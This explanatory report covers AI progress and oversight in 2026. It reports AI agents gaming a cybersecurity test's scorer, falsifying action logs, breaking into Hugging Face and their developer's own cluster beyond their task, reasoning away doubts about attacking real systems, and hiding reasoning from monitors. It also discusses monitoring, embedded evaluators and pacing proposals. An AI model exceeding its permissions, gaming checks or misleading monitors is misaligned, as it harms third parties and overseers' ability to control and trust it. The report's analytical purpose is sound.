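In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used these records to criticise forecasts that extend METR's trend. Naam calculated that, at 80% reliability, these forecasts give task lengths 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This gap seriously undermines reading a 27-hour horizon as a description of office work, but it is a weaker argument against acceleration because the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months. Naam had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be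 ahead, and criticised the company for publishing less than OpenAI.

### How much faster progress has become

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress in improving its models was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. They spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

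The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

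Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raised a more basic difficulty. No scale of AI capability has a unit that stays the same size along the whole scale, as a degree Celsius does. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many index points per month, and nobody can say whether capability itself is improving twice as fast.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for AI's share. Mowshowitz pointed out that METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, which is one reason to give the estimate some weight. He also noted that public models alone would not clearly show the acceleration, and that it becomes hard to dispute only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

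Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In the public version of a report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator, using figures from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic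 acceleration, which Cotra thought it had already met.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also argued that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two:

- Capabilities grow through more computing power for training and through better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods get faster, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allowed a range of 2 to 3.
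- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each. Labour then has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Cotra found the match surprisingly good, but it is only weak confirmation. Self-reports have the faults already described, and the square root is a simplifying assumption. A strict version of Amdahl's law would give a different answer. If experiments took half of all research time and nobody could shorten them, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace of discovery.

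### Whether self-improvement has begun

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on 25 July that "We are now, like, in the singularity", a term for runaway technological change. A researcher's rebuttal, *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), appeared on the science site Mapping Ignorance. OpenAI was more restrained in its own report in September. It announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and added that people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The company repeated in November that "humans are still central to AI development", which Udinmwen (2026) quoted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

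Much of this dispute is over what counts as self-improvement. Self-improvement has begun in the looser sense that Amodei used in September. Full recursive self-improvement has not begun, since METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. However, researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

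It is unclear whether the acceleration is now causing further acceleration. A one-time boost from better tools could also double the rate of progress and leave it there. Cotra's point about easy discoveries counts against a one-time boost, because Anthropic would need more and more help from AI just to maintain the doubled rate. But one year of faster progress is too short to show which explanation is right.

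### Whether oversight is keeping up

AI speeds up some oversight too. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change for defects. In a retrospective test, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. That is valuable because review is a bottleneck, but the check would have missed the other two-thirds. The weak-to-strong project was also alignment research, and OpenAI argues that an automated researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

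Safety research may still benefit less from AI than capabilities research, because fewer of its results can be scored automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for a coin toss. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, and newer models may do better, but the result fits the wider pattern that models improve fastest at work with a clear measure of success.

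A direct test would compare the resources a company puts into safety with those it puts into capabilities. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR reached any conclusion on it.

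## Agent incidents and outages taken as signs of lost control

Incidents are another source of evidence about oversight, because they show what models did when nobody was watching closely enough. By late November 2026, the public had heard about AI agents breaking into another company's servers, AI researchers who feared their own models, and a week in which email, flights and banking all failed. It was easy to read all of this as AI slipping out of human control, but the events were of different kinds:

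- *Misbehaviour in a test*: a model cheats or breaks a rule, and the effects stay inside the test.
- *Acting outside the task*: an agent, meaning a model that carries out actions on computers by itself, affects systems that nobody asked it to touch.
- *Loss of control*: the developer can no longer correct the model or switch it off.
- *Technical failure*: ordinary software or equipment breaks, through a bug or a bad update, without any AI model having chosen to do anything.

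Misbehaviour in a test can turn into action outside the task if the test environment has a gap. Only loss of control matches AFP's line about models escaping, and no incident made public in 2026 clearly reached that point, though the largest came closest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. METR published a report by outside investigators, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

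OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Developers run such tests to find out how dangerous a model's hacking skills are. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited, and OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be very persistent. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

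On 8 July an agent stuck on one of the tasks left a request for help in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found it and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments, which others often split up and passed on.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They looked for ways to fool it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more weight on their search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include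 the check they were worried about.

About 700 agents had joined the attack by the afternoon of 11 July. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One hesitated, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" on the message board, treating that as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to block the transfer of private data.

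The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even small ones matter because people rely on these transcripts to supervise agents.

The agents did serious damage to Hugging Face, though it was far from a catastrophe. OpenAI reported that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some private evaluation data ended up in a public dataset. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, apparently related to benchmarks, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped.

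Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that screens its security data detected the attack, and the company then used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack and made it public on 16 July, when it still did not know who was responsible. By then many of the OpenAI agents' runs had ended, most of them early on 12 July. METR could not establish why.

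Other agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. Between 13 and 19 July they gradually gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the test runs. The next day it linked the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July it said publicly that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI.

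The incident therefore took place in July, although agents had begun leaving one another messages in May. Accounts that place it in September are wrong. One is reportedly an essay about fears of an AI apocalypse in the American science magazine Nautilus, but searches turn up no such essay.

Dating the incident to September is an understandable mistake, because its political effect was greatest that month. Fortune (2026) cited it on 10 September as a tangible example that had helped push anxiety about AI to a record high, and Axios described Washington that day as "already rattled" by it. Amodei used it in his essay that month as a reason to slow down. On 30 September, METR's president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

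### Whether OpenAI lost control

A photo caption in *Fortune*, above Forlini's (2026) article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, said that OpenAI's agents "escaped its control". In one sense they did, because from 8 to 19 July they acted against other people's systems and OpenAI's own while nobody at the company understood what was happening. An internal team had seen signs of the agents' message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. They accidentally wiped the board when they rebuilt the affected system, and the agents had a new one within days.

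In the stricter sense, OpenAI kept control. Once it knew about the attack, it stopped the runs, locked away the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and delayed other training. It describes no attempt by the agents to resist. The agents had acted without OpenAI's knowledge, but nothing in its account shows that it was unable to stop them.

The later break-in at OpenAI is the best evidence against this reading. An agent with administrator rights over its developer's computers might be able to interfere with attempts to stop it, which would be harder for an agent on another company's servers. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) reasonably judged the break-in even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover this stage, and it is the part for which the public relies most on OpenAI's own account.

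OpenAI's strongest point is that it ran the test without controls it already had, the safeguards that protect its customers and the monitors that read models' reasoning. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

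That is encouraging, but OpenAI tuned its monitors during the investigation to recognise the behaviour seen in this incident, so they may do worse on unfamiliar behaviour. The company warned that future incidents may not look like this one.

The attack is a severe case of an agent acting outside its task. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities create the *possibility* of loss-of-control incidents, a more careful claim than the caption's. In September, Azhar (2026) noted in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* that OpenAI had identified six further incidents.

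METR's account of July also has limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its text noted otherwise. There were too many long transcripts for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The broad sequence of events is well supported because OpenAI and METR agree on it, but the exact counts are less certain.

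### Anthropic's own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records. The review found the three incidents disclosed on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described them in detail. Each involved a different organisation, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

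Here too the models were looking for a hidden flag. Anthropic's instructions told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. That was false, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other about how it was set up. The models reached real systems and initially treated them as part of the exercise. They differed in how they responded to signs that the targets were real:

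| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a company and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was real and continued, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security firm's credentials to go further | Suspected it was on the real internet, then argued itself out of it |
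| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic thought these cases were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models had not broken out of anything, because they already had open access to the internet. They also used only basic techniques and kept to their assigned task. These differences make the incidents less severe than the attack on Hugging Face.

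The explanation best fits the research model, which had a false belief and stopped when it learned the truth. It is weakest for Opus 4.7, which realized it was attacking a real company and kept going. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Being misinformed at the start would do little to excuse a person who did the same in a security test.

Anthropic's position changed in the following weeks. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Misconfiguration could not explain this case because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) put the count at nine of 43 runs and acknowledged that the actions had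 affected real people and organisations. That is about one run in five, against six in 141,006 in Anthropic's search. The two rates are not comparable, since most of Anthropic's runs probably had no open connection, but the higher one is a better guide to what this model did when it had internet access and no safeguards.

By 31 August Anthropic was attributing the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This diagnosis is more convincing than the one in July, and it matches what OpenAI found in its own agents, which had reasoned away their doubts to pass a test.

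Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a fourth incident, discovered later because the first search had missed it. It occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of the scan, so the result depends partly on how well one Claude model can spot another's misconduct.

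All of these cases count as a model acting outside its task. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and has reported no difficulty doing so. In the three July cases, it saw no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own or trying to copy itself elsewhere.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's models

An incident shows what one model did on one occasion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addressed the broader question of whether the models the company had in mid-July might cause a catastrophe. It argued that these models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. It also argued that the misalignment Anthropic knew about would probably do little harm, and that the models were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that showed up in every situation.

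METR reviewed this part of the document in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and thought the company's evidence fell far short of what was needed to confidently rule out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

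This verdict does not conflict with the July incidents, because a model can break into a company's database without being able to cause a catastrophe. A model that is safe because it is aligned may remain safe as its skills improve, but this verdict rests on limited ability to do harm. Each more capable successor therefore needs a new assessment, and Anthropic's models have been improving quickly.

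The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, so they could test the company's reasoning better than its facts. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

A month later, on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests".

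This source comes closest to the claim attributed to Veja of everything published that November, and it is the only one here that suggests something near loss of control. The people Mills interviewed were worried about two developments. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable, but also better at cheating to get the reward. And the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The second problem is more serious for oversight because OpenAI's main remedy after July was to monitor models' reasoning more closely.

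The evidence is hard to weigh because the sources are anonymous and Mills did not describe the tests. "Impossible to contain" could mean that a model kept finding ways out of its test environment, or that staff could not shut it down. The first is much more likely. The same sources described a debate over whether to release these models, keep them for internal use or stop training new ones, and a company that had already lost control of a model would not have those choices. One researcher's warning that models would "be able to trick us successfully" was about models smarter than people, which Mills wrote did not yet exist.

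Still, two dozen people are too many to dismiss, and neither company denied the account in the replies that Mills printed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Asked about keeping strong models in-house, Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The July attack supports the point about internal models, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind it.

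Some insiders told Mills the problem could be fixed. Others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely, which goes well beyond anything Anthropic had proposed. A reader who heard these views second-hand could easily have mistaken them for Anthropic's.

### The outages of 11–17 November

Two weeks before that report, a run of unrelated breakdowns had already made people uneasy. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, listed them for the Associated Press:

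| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix, and a failed server upgrade |
| 13 November | A US Federal Aviation Administration network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction in the network |
| 16 November | Payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | A United Airlines system | None reported |
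| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-ins at the hotel company Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

The outages were technical failures. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft ruled out AI and AI agents as the cause of its own. Conspiracy theories still spread on social media, alongside jokes. The nationwide halt to flights was the longest in 25 years, which helps explain why people looked for a single cause.

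AI played an indirect part in at least one outage. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites around the world, and organisations rushed to repair their systems before attackers could exploit them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after being patched, and that this had happened at the NSA. People decided to install the repairs that went wrong, and no model took any action against the network. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported no similar connection for the other outages on the list.

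One event in the same article was a cyberattack. An anonymous source said that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available information, and that it was not clear who. The government's statement about the outages did not cover the breach, and nothing published so far connects it to an AI model.

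## Slowing without stopping: Amodei's plan of September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for wanting AI to advance more slowly. He published his essay on Saturday 12 September, at the end of a difficult week for Anthropic. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) traced that week's debate to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

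In June, Favaro and Clark had wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. Amodei now argued that companies should slow down but not stop.

### What pacing means

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

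Suppose a company normally starts training its next model as soon as it finishes the last one. Under pacing, it might first spend three months studying the finished model and correcting its faults. New models would still appear, but each step up in capability would take longer. Under a pause, the company would not start on a more capable model until the pause ended.

A coordinated pause and pacing also differ in who decides when it is safe to continue. In a coordinated pause, that depends on the terms of the agreement, which Favaro and Clark left open. Under pacing, the company decides and the evaluators check its work. Amodei's definition doesn't specify how much time is adequate, so two people could accept it and want very different speeds. It also doesn't specify what happens if the evaluators think the company needs more time. Pacing could even turn into a pause if a company never managed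 to make a model safe.

### The employees' letter of July

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' letter of 28 July, which he had signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao, also signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories on the code-sharing site GitHub, records 1,134 signatures by the end of 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The count passed 1,200 the next day.

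The AI workers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". Amodei's essay went further six weeks later.

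The US government was already slowing some releases. Nolan reported that it had spent two months restricting advanced models with few rules and little transparency, and that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. This may be one reason the companies wanted rules that applied to everyone.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei's first concern was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled supports his claim about the speed, subject to the uncertainties already described.

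His second concern was the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July. He feared that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

This forecast is much less certain than the first concern. The July attack fell far short of controlling the internet, and defenders also have AI. But the two concerns reinforce each other, because faster progress leaves less time to correct a fault before it passes to more capable models.

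Amodei also explained why he wanted to slow down now when he had seen little sense in doing so in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. His objection was that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or do much deceiving or hacking. He wrote that studying their alignment risks was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

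The signatories of the 2023 letter, however, wanted AI companies and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would then audit. This resembles the first two steps of Amodei's plan, and work on both could have started before any model was dangerous. Three years of preparation would have been useful, because in September 2026 Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Amodei's reply is stronger on the technical research, since the failures that worry him most appeared only once models could work as agents.

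### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei wrote that gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. How much companies would have to slow down to gain that time depends on how far away those levels are. If they are *T* years away at today's pace, and every developer slows to a fraction *f* of that pace, the world gains *T*/*f* − *T* years:

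| Time left at today's pace | Pace needed to gain one year | Pace needed to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | One third of today's | One fifth of today's |
| 1 year | One half | One third |
| 2 years | Two thirds | One half |

Amodei did not say that his 6–12 months for a dangerous botnet was also the time left before critical capability. If it was, gaining one or two years would require a severe slowdown. Halving the pace would only return Anthropic to roughly the speed METR measured for the period before October 2025. Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast", which fits a modest slowdown better than a cut to a third or a fifth of the current pace. The calculation also assumes that every leading developer slows down, because the models of any developer that continued at full speed would reach the critical level on the original date.

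The aftermath of the July attack suggests that researchers could use the time well. Within weeks, OpenAI had run experiments that nobody could have run on the models of 2023. It studied what its agents did and found that its ordinary product safeguards made similar attacks far rarer.

But these fixes deal with failures that people have already seen. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but doubted Amodei's assumption that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. The harder case is a model more capable than the people checking it. Amodei's comparison with bacteria could apply again there, since today's models may be as poor a guide to such a model as the models of 2023 were to today's.

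An extra year would therefore probably help with the misbehaviour seen in 2026, but might help less with the dangers that worry Amodei most. It would also help only if it were spent on safety work. Outsiders could not easily tell whether it was, because Anthropic dropped METR's planned check on how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

### Evaluators inside the companies

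Under the first of the plan's three steps, every frontier AI company would host embedded evaluators, a team of outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models. Amodei called this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

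Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei wanted more because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singled this out as the most important admission in Amodei's essay.

Outside testers have usually examined a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late:

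- A model can do harm while its developer is using it internally, long before release.
- Much of the risk depends on the monitoring and procedures around a model, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had a stake in the idea. But a check before release would indeed have missed the internal model behind the July attack.

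This is the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. SecureBio, another evaluator, was also working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face was in early talks.

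Six METR employees now have desks, equipment and internal tools at Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That power matters a great deal, as METR's heavily redacted November assessment showed.

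Evaluators' financial independence is another difficulty. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough that one client's fees may not sway it, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the technology.

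Evaluators' access also has to lead to public reporting and action on problems. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* on 21 September. The paper recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating problems. It suggested starting with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and how well aligned the models are. Evaluators also need sound methods, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported widespread doubts about the state of the science.

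The first step lets outsiders see what Anthropic is doing, but even a perfect evaluator would not slow development without something else to enforce. The company could complete this step and keep training at full speed.

### Coordination among companies in democracies

The slowdown would come in the second step, when frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

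The difficulty is competition law (antitrust law in the US). When rivals agree to limit what they sell, customers tend to pay more and get less. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to hold back better models for six months, the agreement could look like a cartel, and they couldn't rely on good intentions as a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that the ban protected public safety.

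In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause described in Anthropic's June report. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that fear of an antitrust investigation may lead companies to avoid even much milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing and sharing information.

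How serious the problem is depends on the form of the agreement. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, compared four ways for developers to stop when a model shows dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under pressure from the public.
- Developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- A single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers agree to pause if any model fails.
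- The law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The legal risk is greatest when rivals promise one another to stop, and they are still making that promise if they bring in an auditor. A legal requirement avoids the problem because each company then answers to the government instead of its competitors. A government could also exempt certain safety agreements from competition law. Either measure would count as the support Amodei asked for.

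### Coordination with China

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments (in practice, mainly China) as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Amodei combined the offer with measures to hold China back. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted his hope that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In the same article, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called the argument contradictory because Amodei sought China's cooperation while trying to slow the country down.

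The two aims can be compatible. A larger lead would let American companies slow down without losing first place, and might give China a reason to negotiate. But Chinese officials could also see a joint slowdown as a way to preserve that lead. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, cited a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. Amodei's language could therefore weaken support for his third step in the West as well as in China.

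Governments have made a small start. In November Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) had reported in early October that the US president had turned down broader cooperation, despite progress at a summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

### What other companies took up

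Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", he wrote in a post reprinted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He did not mention limits agreed among companies or coordination with China, so he committed only to the first step of the plan, which does not by itself slow development.

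Elon Musk also responded favourably, according to Karpf. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) counted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the supporters. Neither account mentions a promise from Musk or Hassabis like Altman's, and supporting the idea of pacing commits a company to little until someone sets a pace.

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that President Trump and six companies had signed it, and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Musk's xAI. The signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, so the Accord spread a weaker form of Amodei's first step across much of the industry.

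The accord is not a pacing agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, pointed out that it is also voluntary and creates no legally binding rules.

The Accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to weaken Altman's promise. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but said the arrangement fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz hoped this first phase would lead to the fuller access Altman had promised.

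### Whether companies should set their own pace

Karpf's main objection to the plan is that the AI industry should not regulate itself, even if Amodei means well. Amodei had cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replied that the supervisors are there because the law requires it, and that they are backed by the threat of heavy fines.

Karpf also doubted that evaluators could stay independent while sitting beside much better-paid employees. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicted that an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

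Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made the case against METR in particular. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw if they applied to it, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

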